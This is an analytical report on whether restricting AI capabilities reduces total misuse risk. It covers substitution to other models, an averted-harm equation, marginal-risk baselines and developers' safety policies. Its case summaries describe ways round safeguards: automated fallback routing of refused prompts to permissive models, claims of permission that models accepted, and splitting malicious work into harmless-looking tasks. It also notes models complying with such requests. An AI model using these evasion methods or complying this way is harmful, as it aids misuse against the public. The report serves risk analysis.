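# Estimating whether restricting an AI capability lowers total risk

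## How blocked use differs from averted harm

AI developers, and occasionally governments, withhold some of a model's capabilities because some users might cause serious harm with them. A restriction is any step that keeps some users from a capability, and the restricted model is the model whose capability is withheld. Restrictions stop many requests, but the harm they prevent is a separate quantity that is harder to measure, because a person turned away by one model may give up or may get the same help from another. Judging whether a restriction lowers total risk therefore requires estimating what blocked people do next and how far they get.

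In May 2026 a classifier (a program that screens requests to a model) blocked a request to Claude, the model family of the US company Anthropic, for help with a grant application. The proposed research would make a virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to US models from countries where Anthropic offers no service. The platform's developers had built a fallback that sent prompts Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and later routed biology prompts to more permissive models, with a test that failed if a sensitive prompt reached Claude. The research also continued. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists intended harm, and similar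 work could help vaccine development, so the amount of harm at stake is also uncertain.

A blocked request can end in roughly five ways. One is that the person gives up, in which case the restriction has averted whatever harm the attempt would have done. Case reports rarely include this outcome, because someone who gives up leaves little for an investigator to find. Readers who rely only on case reports will therefore tend to overestimate how often people keep trying after being blocked.

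A blocked user may also carry on without AI. By the time Anthropic banned its accounts, a weapons-engineering cell in Yemen had built an offline simulation toolkit that works without Claude. This outcome can be hard to recognise from outside. In October 2025 ChatGPT refused to help a user with ties to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister. Later that month the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) concludes that the operation apparently went ahead without ChatGPT. It is less clear whether it went ahead without AI, because the user's reports mention Chinese models running on local machines.

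Some blocked users move to a weaker model. Anthropic found a researcher in an unsupported region who had spent weeks planning work on bird flu in mammals. Its classifiers blocked that subject on the stronger models, so all the exchanges were with two of the weakest. Anthropic judged that those models gave mainly clerical help. Other users find a model that serves them just as well. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analysed prompt logs that the security group Cisco Talos had collected from attackers' computers. One attacker switched from a censored model to an uncensored version, which completed the task.

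The last possibility is that the person gets past the restriction anyway. In most of the logs Biasini describes, the model complied when the user just said they had permission.

### Kinds of restriction

What a blocked person can do next depends partly on the kind of restriction. The main kinds in current use are these:

- Refusal. The model or its classifiers decline certain requests. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it arranged for queries on some topics to get an answer from a less capable model instead, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).
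- Blocking by location. OpenAI does not allow access from China. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a covert influence network, probably Chinese, that got in through VPNs, services that disguise where a user is.
- Identity checks. Anthropic's help page, in the two versions that Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* compares, tells users that they may have to verify their identity before they can use certain capabilities.
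- Limited or staged release. The Chinese developer Z.AI let vetted security partners evaluate its model GLM-5.3 first, then widened access, and published the model itself last. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, offer this as an example for others.
- Removal of training data. The developer filters out hazardous material so that the model never learns it. Tse and colleagues count this among the most durable defences available, though a user can still hand the missing information to the finished model.
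- Withdrawal. In June 2026 Anthropic halted access to its most advanced models after the US government declared them a security risk and barred all non-US users, as Good Morning America's *Anthropic halts access to powerful AI model* (2026) reported. Anthropic later restored access to Fable 5.

Most of these restrictions depend on the developer's control over the running model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that training produces, and run it without the developer's oversight. The developer cannot recall the released parameters, check who is using them or switch off an account. Filtering the training data still has an effect after release, as does any safety training that survives tampering. The developer's lack of control also makes open-weight models an important alternative for blocked users.

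Vetted access combines a limited release with checks on applicants. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) presents two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5.2 is open to all users and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5.2 is for organisations that apply through one of two verification programmes, for cyber defenders or life scientists. The capability therefore still exists, and the restriction determines who may use it.

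A blocked Fable user may still get help, because the product routes many flagged queries to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, in most applications flagged cybersecurity queries go to Claude Opus 4.8 and flagged biology queries go to Claude Opus 5. How much protection this gives depends on how weak the second model is, and Opus 5's capability is not negligible. In one of Anthropic's misuse cases, it drafted a complete grant application on how a family of viruses evades immunity in about an hour. The classifiers had allowed the request because the project's stated aim was to weaken the virus.

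### What counts of refusals and bans leave out

Companies publish the numbers that are easy to collect. Anthropic (2025) reported banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 and 690,000 in the next six months, with 35,000 appeals and about 1,000 reversals in the later period. The drop of more than a third could mean that fewer people were misusing Claude, but it could equally mean that detection got worse or that an operation registering accounts in bulk moved to another company. The totals are consistent with all three explanations, which have different implications for safety.

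The number of accounts is also a poor measure of the number of people. In cases Anthropic published in 2026, one account was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, while a single Iranian actor used free accounts in 16 one-person organisations. A Russian team developing attack drones had nine accounts and used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work.

Refusal counts have a different weakness because they mix dangerous requests with harmless ones. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic says that the safeguards are as robust as before. If that is right, most of the blocks that disappeared had been stopping legitimate work, and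 anyone using the block count to measure safety would wrongly conclude that protection had fallen by more than half.

A high refusal rate can also coincide with little protection. Anthropic reports that nine in ten of the Iranian actor's openly malicious requests were refused. The actor then split the work into small web-development tasks that each looked harmless, and obtained a phishing portal and working malware.

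Weighting cases by seriousness helps somewhat. Anthropic has scored misusers from 0 to 100 on the threat the actor poses, the model's contribution to the harm, and the observed or potential impact. Such a score distinguishes a teenager's prank from a state intrusion, but it only describes what happened on Claude. Estimating averted harm also requires knowing what would have happened without the restriction, and logs of blocked requests don't contain that information.

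### The quantities to estimate

Expected harm is the number of attempts, times the probability that an attempt succeeds, times the harm a successful attempt causes. A model can raise any of the three. Its uplift is the extra expected harm per attempt that it enables, compared with using no AI. Anthropic uses the word in nearly the same sense, to mean how much more harm an actor causes with AI than without it, and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. A restriction can remove at most the uplift, because the person can still do whatever harm they could do unaided.

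Blocked demand is the set of attempts at harmful use that a restriction stops on the restricted model. Some of these attempts continue with an alternative, meaning the best other model or tool that the blocked actor can and would use. The substitution rate is the share that continues, so if 60 of 100 blocked attempts go on with another model, the rate is 60%. Whether a model counts as an alternative depends on the actor. Tse and colleagues point out that running and retraining the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so such a model may not be an alternative for a person with a laptop unless someone else hosts it. A person may also not know that a suitable model exists, or may distrust the people who offer it.

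The harm ratio is the uplift from the alternative people end up using, divided by the uplift from the restricted model they wanted. It equals one when the alternative adds as much expected harm as the restricted model would have. Anthropic estimated that the bird flu researcher received substantially less help than a stronger Claude model would have given, which implies a low ratio. However, Anthropic was judging its own safeguards and could not see what the researcher may have been doing on other companies' models.

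Severity also varies by actor type, meaning a group of potential misusers with similar skill, resources and intent, so an average over all blocked people can be badly misleading. If 95 of 100 blocked people give up and five move to another model, the restriction looks like a success, but it may have prevented no attacks if only those five could have carried one out. There is some reason to worry about this pattern, because openly malicious requests are the easiest to refuse, and Anthropic observes that they often come from unsophisticated people.

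Tse and colleagues distinguish four types of actor by what each can do with an open-weight model: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and well-resourced actors with means comparable to a developer's. They add that the types interact. A professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, which an ordinary user then only needs to know how to download. Substitution by a few experts can thus raise the substitution rate for everyone else.

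The evidence does not settle whether AI helps novices or experts more, so it does not establish which group restrictions should target. Biasini found that skill largely determined what attackers got out of AI. Novices produced working malicious tools with few functions, while advanced users built complex ones. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) modelled nine attack scenarios and found that current AI raised total risk in seven, without consistently favouring low-skilled or high-skilled attackers. The paper advises against using its exact numbers for decisions.

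A short equation combines these quantities into a net effect. They are easy to confuse with marginal risk, which is the risk that a model adds relative to a stated baseline. The result depends heavily on the choice of baseline, which is disputed. Tse and colleagues write that an open model adds very little if it only reproduces what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere. The same model could look dangerous if the baseline were a world without AI.

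### Two opposed intuitions

One common view is that blocked users will get the capability elsewhere, because there are many capable models, some of which cannot be recalled, and the people most worth stopping will look hardest for a substitute. The virology platform fits this view closely because its developers automated the search for a substitute. On the same reasoning, a restriction mostly burdens honest users. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models and argued that defenders need capabilities comparable to those attackers already have. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports both the letter and the reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who thought it at least as likely that open weights would make safeguards harder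 to develop.

The other view is that every barrier helps. Most people who try something harmful are not especially determined, and searching for another model takes time and may expose them. Those who find one may have to settle for a worse model, and more of their attempts will fail. Anthropic reports that one criminal group held stolen access keys to several companies' models and still tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, all without success, which suggests the group did not think the models it already had were just as good. Developers can also justify each release in turn by saying that others already offer the same capability, and Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk, each acceptable alone, can add up to a large one.

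The Takaichi campaign supports this view less than it first appears to, because nobody can say how it would have done with ChatGPT's help. It went almost unnoticed, and the most-watched of its YouTube videos that OpenAI found had four views. ChatGPT's refusal could explain that, but so could the social media platforms' enforcement, since by the user's own account they had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. In other cases, OpenAI found that the popularity of the posting accounts mattered more than the use of AI.

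Either view can be right about a given group of users, and neither is a safe default. The virology platform and the bird flu researcher both ran into Anthropic's biology safeguards in the same spring. The platform sent its sensitive prompts to a competitor. The researcher, who had already disguised their location and identity, exchanged thousands of messages with Anthropic's two weakest models and switched from one to the other only when Anthropic retired the first.

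## An equation for the net effect of a restriction

The virology platform and the bird flu researcher differed in whether they moved to a more permissive model and in how much help they ended up with. A short equation can combine these two factors with the amount of harm at stake to estimate what a restriction achieves. The equation draws on existing works, but none of them states it in this form. Most of its inputs are hard to measure, so it is mainly useful for showing which numbers an argument about a restriction depends on.

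### The calculation for one actor type

The equation starts from expected harm, which is the number of attempts multiplied by the probability of success and the harm per success. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) splits attempts into the number of actors and the number of attempts each makes per year, because AI can draw in new actors as well as speed up existing ones. It then estimates each factor for attackers without AI and for attackers with it, and treats the difference in expected harm as the risk that AI adds.

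Judging a restriction takes one more estimate, for attackers who use the alternative. Take N blocked attempts by people of one actor type, and let B be the expected harm of an attempt made without AI. With the restricted model each attempt would do expected harm of B + U, where U is the uplift. If there were no restriction, the total would therefore be N × (B + U). Under the restriction, a share s of the attempts continues with the alternative, whose uplift is r × U, and the rest fall back on B. The total is then N × (B + s × r × U). When the second total is subtracted from the first, B cancels:

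Harm averted = N × U × (1 − s × r)

The product s × r is the fraction of the uplift that remains after the restriction. If 60% of the attempts continue with a model that gives half the uplift, 30% of the uplift remains and the restriction removes the other 70%.

N counts only the attempts that the restriction stops, so it excludes a person who rephrases a refused request and gets the answer. B drops out because the equation assumes people without an alternative still try unaided. If they give up instead, the restriction also prevents B, and the equation slightly understates the gain. If nobody would make an attempt without AI, its B is zero and all of its harm counts as uplift.

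AI affects more than an attack's success rate. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* found that the number of actors, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack all contributed to the added risk across its nine attack scenarios, and that no single factor dominated. A test that measures only success rates will therefore miss part of U. It will also miss part of the difference between two models if one is slower and allows fewer attempts in a year.

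An analyst also cannot determine U from a capability score alone. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) observed that companies with limits on what they would release had defined those limits by a model's capabilities rather than the risk it poses. These two measures can give different results. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), the same cyber capability could reach OpenAI's "High" threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's, which depends on additional expected harm at a severe scale. The paper concludes that capability evidence must be translated into expected annual harm under specified release conditions before anyone can compare the thresholds. Estimating U requires the same translation.

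### Adding up the types

For a whole population, the calculation is done separately for each actor type and the results are added. Two costs then come off the total:

Net effect = sum over actor types of N × U × (1 − s × r), minus harm from lost defensive use, minus harm from lost monitoring

Lost defensive use means the attacks that defenders would have used the withheld capability to prevent. Lost monitoring means the information the developer no longer gets about people who have gone elsewhere.

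An invented example with two types of actor shows why the order of the steps matters. It uses arbitrary units of harm and sets the two costs to zero for now.

| | Low-skill actors | Skilled actors |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked attempts (N) | 1,000 | 20 |
| Uplift per attempt (U) | 0.8 | 100 |
| Harm at stake (N × U) | 800 | 2,000 |
| Substitution rate (s) | 0.3 | 0.95 |
| Harm ratio (r) | 0.5 | 0.75 |
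| Share of uplift that survives (s × r) | 0.15 | 0.7125 |
| Harm averted | 680 | 575 |

The restriction averts 1,255 of 2,800 units, or 45%. An analyst who first averaged s and r over all 1,020 attempts would get about 0.31 and 0.50, and would conclude that only 16% of the uplift survives. The analyst would then estimate that the restriction averts 84% of the harm, nearly twice the true figure.

The error arises because the most harmful actors substitute most. Skilled actors make 2% of the attempts but account for 71% of the harm at stake, so an average over attempts gives them almost no weight. Weighting s and r by harm at stake brings the estimate down to 48%. A small error remains because averaging s and r separately doesn't account for skilled actors being high on both. Weighting the product s × r by harm at stake gives exactly 45%.

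There are reasons to expect this pattern in real cases as well as in the invented table. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), the closest published model to the equation, separates sophisticated adversaries from opportunistic ones. Sophisticated adversaries can steal a model, buy access through intermediaries or turn to a foreign release. Opportunistic adversaries have few such routes, and easy access mainly increases their number. Money also affects the harm ratio. Mozilla's figures, reported by Tom's Hardware in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, show that open models trail the leaders by more when they have to fit on a single server or chip. A poorly equipped actor may therefore have a much weaker alternative than a rich one.

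The example also suggests that an analyst would learn more from a good test of what the 20 skilled actors can do with the alternative than from a survey of the thousand low-skill actors. Doubling the low-skill actors' substitution rate from 0.3 to 0.6 would reduce the harm averted by 120 units, while raising the skilled actors' harm ratio from 0.75 to 0.9 would reduce it by 285.

### When a restriction backfires

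A weaker alternative shrinks the gain from a restriction but cannot turn it into a loss. The substitution rate s is a share, so it never exceeds one, and r is below one for a weaker alternative, so s × r is also below one. Even if every blocked person moved to a model that gave 90% of the uplift, the restriction would still avert 10% of the harm at stake. The objection that people will just use another model is therefore an argument that the benefit is small, and a critic would need a further argument to show that the restriction does damage.

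The product s × r can exceed one only if the harm ratio r is greater than 1/s, so the alternative has to enable more expected harm than the restricted model would have. In the example, the ratio must be above 1.05 for the skilled actors and above 3.3 for the low-skill actors.

A less capable model can add more harm than the restricted one if nobody monitors its use, as when people run an open-weight model on their own machines. Suppose the restricted model would add 100 units of harm per attempt if unmonitored, but its developer would detect and stop half of the attempts. Its uplift is then 50 units per attempt. An unmonitored open-weight model that adds 70 units has a harm ratio r of 70/50, or 1.4. If the share s of blocked users who switch to it is 80%, s × r is 1.12, and the restriction increases harm by 12% of what those blocked would have added with the restricted model.

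This result assumes that if the developer did not refuse the requests, it would answer them under close watch. If the developer could not tell malicious users from honest ones, the restricted model's uplift would be close to 100, the ratio would fall to 0.7 and the restriction would help. So the argument that a restriction backfires through lost oversight depends partly on the oversight working.

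Bitcoin mining is an example from outside AI. Miners compete for rewards that do not shrink when some of them shut down, so a ban in one country makes mining more profitable elsewhere and the activity moves. The substitution rate is close to one, so the outcome depends on the harm ratio, which here is the carbon intensity of electricity in the new locations relative to the old. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (Ibañez, Ladda and colleagues, 2024), written by researchers at blockchain research organisations, estimates that bans in countries with low-carbon power can raise global emissions. The paper also reviews two earlier forecasts for a ban in China, which differ only in where they assume the miners go. Emissions would fall by 0.2% if miners spread out in proportion to where mining already took place, and rise by 4.4% if they went wherever relocation was most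 profitable.

Lost defensive use and lost monitoring can also flip the sign of the net effect. In the two-type example, the restriction does net harm once these two losses together exceed 1,255 units. If they totaled 1,500 units, the true net effect would be a harm of 245 units, but an analyst who had averaged first would wrongly report a gain of about 860.

Monitoring can enter the calculation in two places, so it is easy to count twice. If people who move to an unwatched model succeed more often, r already includes that effect. The separate term for lost monitoring should cover only the wider loss, for example when a developer no longer sees a new method of attack in time to warn other potential targets.

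Commey considers a state adversary that already has an adequate substitute. For that actor, s and r both equal one, so the restriction prevents none of the harm that actor would cause, while defenders still lose the tool. Commey concludes that such a restriction is justified only if the opportunistic misuse and rare severe losses it avoids elsewhere outweigh what defenders lose.

Defenders can look for substitutes too, and the sooner they find one, the less they lose from a restriction. Commey assumes that each group has a constant chance per unit of time of finding a substitute, and shows that restriction gives sophisticated adversaries an access advantage exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do. In the paper's illustrative baseline, adversaries take about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43. Restriction can still be the better policy when adversaries are faster.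 If the capability is five times as useful for attack as for defence, releasing it can help adversaries more than defenders even though adversaries would have found a substitute sooner. Restriction is also better, however quickly sophisticated adversaries find substitutes, if opportunistic misuse is severe enough.

### What delay is worth

So far s and r have been fixed, but they can change as alternatives improve. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and that two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As a capability gets cheaper, more developers can supply it and the harm ratio rises towards one, so a restriction may delay harm by only months.

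A restriction might target a capability that would otherwise cause 100 units of harm a month, with a substitution rate of 0.9. The alternative's harm ratio starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.1 a month until the alternative matches the restricted model in the sixth month. The harm averted falls from 55 units in the first month to 46, 37, 28, 19 and then 10, where it stays because one person in ten still finds no alternative or doesn't look for one. Over the first year, the restriction averts 255 of 1,200 units, or 21%. A developer who measured the harm ratio only at launch and assumed it would stay constant would have expected the restriction to avert 660 units.

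The six-month catch-up in this example is close to what testers have measured. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. But a gap between release dates is only a rough guide to how soon a particular actor can substitute. Commey notes that Kimi K3, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, became downloadable 11 days after its announcement, but that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it. Moonshot offered hosted access from the day of the announcement, but people without such hardware could not readily run their own copy even after the download appeared. The substitution rate can also rise over time as more people find a substitute. At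 Commey's baseline speed, 61% of sophisticated adversaries would have an adequate substitute after one year and 85% after two.

The value of a delay depends on whether the harm recurs. If criminals commit the same fraud every month, each month without the tool prevents a month of fraud, even if nobody does anything else. A person planning a single attack may wait until an alternative is available. If the attack would do 100 units of expected harm today and an equally good alternative arrives in six months, the delay alone averts nothing. It averts 30 units if defences have improved enough by then to cut the expected harm by 30%. For rare and severe attacks, which are the usual reason for restricting a capability, the value of a delay may therefore depend mostly on what others do in the meantime to reduce the harm.

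The AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this period an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that keeping a fixed level of capability out of circulation indefinitely would become ever more invasive and less effective, but that a limited delay is still valuable. The time could be used to help operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, for example, or to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Toner also favours better forecasts of dangerous capabilities, since an early warning lengthens the buffer without restricting anyone. She acknowledges that if AI advances very quickly or the necessary changes are hard to make, the buffer may be too short to prevent catastrophic attacks.

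Unlike restrictions, better defences reduce the harm from every model at once. Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the expected damage from a capability while holding its spread fixed. In the two-type example, 1,545 units of harm still occur under the restriction, nearly all of it from skilled actors with a good alternative. Defences that cut all harm by a fifth would avert 309 of those units. They would also lower U, which would reduce the benefit of continuing to restrict the model.

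A delay helps only if defenders finish their work in time. Commey calculates the probability that selected defenders, given early access, deploy protection before adversaries obtain a substitute and before a scheduled public release. This probability equals the defenders' rate divided by the sum of the two groups' rates, multiplied by the probability that at least one group finishes before the release. If defenders need two years on average and adversaries three months, a year of early access gives defenders an 11% chance of success, and extending it indefinitely adds almost nothing. With Commey's baseline values, under which defenders need about five months and adversaries about a year, the chance is about 70%. Announcing a year's head start therefore tells people little about its value unless the developer also says how fast its partners can deploy.

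### What the equation omits

The equation counts only people who wanted the restricted model and were blocked. It leaves out new demand for the alternative, which a restriction can create by giving people a reason to try other models. The security company Hacktron, for example, tests open-weight models partly because leading models may fall under export controls or stop answering security questions (Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*). Legitimate customers like Hacktron do no harm by switching, but their money and technical work may help the alternatives improve, which would raise the harm ratio for everyone.

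The calculation can include new malicious users, each of whom contributes r × U. The gain disappears once there are 1/r − s new attempts for every blocked attempt of the same type. In the two-type example, 1,700 new low-skill attempts would cancel the gain from the low-skill actors, but only eight new skilled attempts would cancel the gain from the skilled ones.

When everyone switches, s is one and the threshold becomes (1 − r)/r. *Debunking the claim that abstinence is usually healthier for smokers than switching* (Phillips, 2009), a paper that advocates low-risk nicotine products, uses this formula to calculate how many new users would offset the benefit of one smoker switching. The number is 19 for a product with 5% of the risk of cigarettes. *Relative Risk Perceptions between Snus and Cigarettes in a Snus-Prevalent Society* cites a similar modelling estimate of 14 to 25 for snus, a form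 of oral tobacco. New demand is a minor concern for tobacco policy because the alternative is so much safer. For an AI model with a harm ratio of 0.75, only one new user for every three who switched would offset the benefit.

The equation also doesn't account for people using several models together. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) shows that testing models one at a time can miss risks that arise when someone combines them. The harm ratio r should therefore describe the best combination still available to a blocked actor, which may include whatever the restricted model still allows. Testing the alternative alone may underestimate r.

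The equation also treats actor types as independent, although experts who switch to a substitute can make switching easier for everyone else. It counts only harm, but a restriction that lowers total harm may still be a bad policy if it blocks enough useful work. Commey includes benefits such as privacy and competition, along with a one-time penalty for irreversible releases. When 13 inputs were varied together, these benefits and the risks of relying on a controlled system affected the ranking of policies at least as much as the speed of substitution did.

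Finally, a single number doesn't show how uncertain the inputs are. Murray and colleagues ask experts for a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, then use simulation to carry the whole range through the calculation. In the two-type example, if the harm ratio for skilled actors could lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1, the restriction averts between 28% and 62% of the harm at stake. Commey's comparison of controlled access with three forms of wider release was also sensitive to uncertainty in the inputs. Controlled access came out best in 7.7% of cases when the inputs varied over narrow ranges and in 32.3% when they varied over wide ones. Those ranges were assumptions rather than estimates from data.

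## Which baseline developers measure risk against

The uplift U in the equation compares having the model with having no AI at all. When AI companies decide how strong a model's safeguards need to be, they often ask instead how much risk the model adds to a world that already contains other companies' models. Both are measures of marginal risk, but they use different baselines.

The idea of marginal risk gained ground in AI policy during a dispute about open-weight models. In February 2024, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that most research on the dangers of such models had not compared them with what was already available. For instance, a study might show that an open model gives accurate information about pandemic pathogens without checking whether the same information was already on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues ask analysts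 to name the threat and the people behind it, describe the risk and the defences that exist without open models, and only then present evidence of added risk. Analysts should also consider how easily new defences could deal with the added risk, and state their assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven misuse studies against these steps and found six incomplete. They concluded that none of the six showed an added risk on its own, but not that the six were wrong.

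Their own preliminary findings varied with the kind of misuse. They judged that open image models posed a considerable marginal risk of fake sexual images, because non-experts could use them to depict specific people and many of the models ran on a phone or laptop. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, partly because they knew of no attackers who had succeeded with open models. That judgement is now nearly three years old, and the UK's AI Security Institute has since estimated that leading open-weight models are only months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. A finding about marginal risk should include its date, because both the model and the baseline change.

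Kapoor and colleagues also pointed out that the baseline can be hypothetical. To compare an open release with access through a company's own servers, an analyst has to test how well the company's safeguards work, since people can get around those too. The researchers acknowledged that their method is not enough to decide whether to release a model, because it does not weigh the benefits of release or the downsides of withholding it, and it covers only dangers that someone has already thought of.

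### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, distinguish two baselines. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the already available models that enable the most risk. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that developers were inconsistent about which baseline they meant.

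The choice of baseline matters most over a series of releases. Suppose a type of attack would cause 100 units of expected harm a year without AI. Developers then release ten models in turn, each raising expected harm 8% above the previous level. They all follow a rule that no model may add more than 10%.

| Model | Expected harm after release | Increase over the post-AI baseline | Increase over the pre-AI baseline |
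|---|---|---|---|
| First | 108 | 8% | 8% |
| Third | 126 | 8% | 26% |
| Sixth | 159 | 8% | 59% |
| Tenth | 216 | 8% | 116% |

Every model passes, and expected harm more than doubles. If the rule had instead allowed an increase of up to 50% over the pre-AI baseline, the sixth model would have failed. A post-AI rule also gives developers a reason to split a large increase across several releases. A new model that adds 17% would exceed the 10% limit, but the developer can reach the same level with two releases that add 8% each.

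The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include the largest US developers, calls this pattern "risk creep". Its *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* also gives the case against a fixed baseline. Such a baseline could hold back a careful company while others go ahead with weaker safeguards, and it ignores changes in the threat that have nothing to do with AI. The Forum left open whether the baseline should move.

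Part of the disagreement disappears once each baseline is used for the question it suits. A pre-AI baseline shows how much danger AI has added in total, which a government needs to know when it considers whether to act. A post-AI baseline shows what one company's restriction achieves given everything else available, which the equation for the net effect estimates. In the example, the tenth developer could truthfully report that withholding its model would have prevented only 16 of the 216 units, but this would not be evidence that 216 units is an acceptable level.

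### Rivals' models in six companies' policies

Many AI companies publish safety frameworks, policies that set out what safeguards they will apply as their models become more dangerous. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) reviewed these frameworks for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit in London. Thirteen organisations had published a framework by October 2025, and at least six of these frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

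| Company | Version reviewed | How other developers' models could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 | It might lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent measures |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It might adjust its safeguards if another developer's model has high-risk capabilities without comparable protection |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | It might adjust security levels for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security |
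| Meta | February 2025 | A model reaches the "critical" threshold only if a threat scenario would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | It considers uplift beyond existing tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | It considers uplift beyond public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

Meta's test gives rivals the most weight. Read literally, it would put two equally dangerous models below the critical threshold, because each could enable the scenario without the other. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

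OpenAI attached the most conditions. Before lowering a safeguard, it would have to rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed and judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

These clauses were fairly new. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed looser restrictions only in an extreme emergency and in consultation with governments. Anthropic added the broader clause in October 2024. The first frameworks from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no such clauses. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September, but it also loosened another condition. The earlier wording, which the Frontier Model Forum quotes, let Google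 adjust security levels if comparable models had not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks. By September, Google could do so if the comparable models merely had weaker security.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 of 8 July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and no longer commits the company to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen. The plans it will follow regardless of competitors include its current protections against help with chemical and biological weapons, including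 its classifiers.

The new policy also regulates how Anthropic may use the marginal-risk argument. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, which must estimate the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. If Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk industry-wide but goes ahead partly because its own share is small, it must compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it did to encourage regulation. When the argument plays a major role, the decision needs approval from the chief executive, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the reports as a way for Anthropic to signal that it considers industry-level risk unacceptable.

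An appendix to the policy makes two commitments that depend partly on competitors. Both concern models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their protection. Neither commitment covers the case where at least one competitor has a comparable model and weak safeguards, which is where substitution matters most. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in that case too.

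OpenAI's position is less settled. Its clause on rivals is in the Preparedness Framework, which stayed in use after OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI may change or remove the clause. When OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model in the autumn, it said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it needed more time to meet its own safety standards. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon describe their 2025 policies, which the companies may have revised since.

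Both Anthropic and OpenAI still use a fixed baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous. OpenAI's 2026 framework compares the help a model gives a novice in creating a known biological or chemical threat with the help available from 2021 tools. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses as its baseline a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A rival's release therefore cannot make a model count as less dangerous under these thresholds and can only affect how the company responds to the danger.

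### When lowering a safeguard leaves total risk unchanged

A company that lowers a safeguard because of a rival's model assumes that the safeguard was preventing almost no harm, or, in the equation's terms, that s × r is close to one. Williams and colleagues examine what must be true for this assumption to hold, starting with what the company would need to know.

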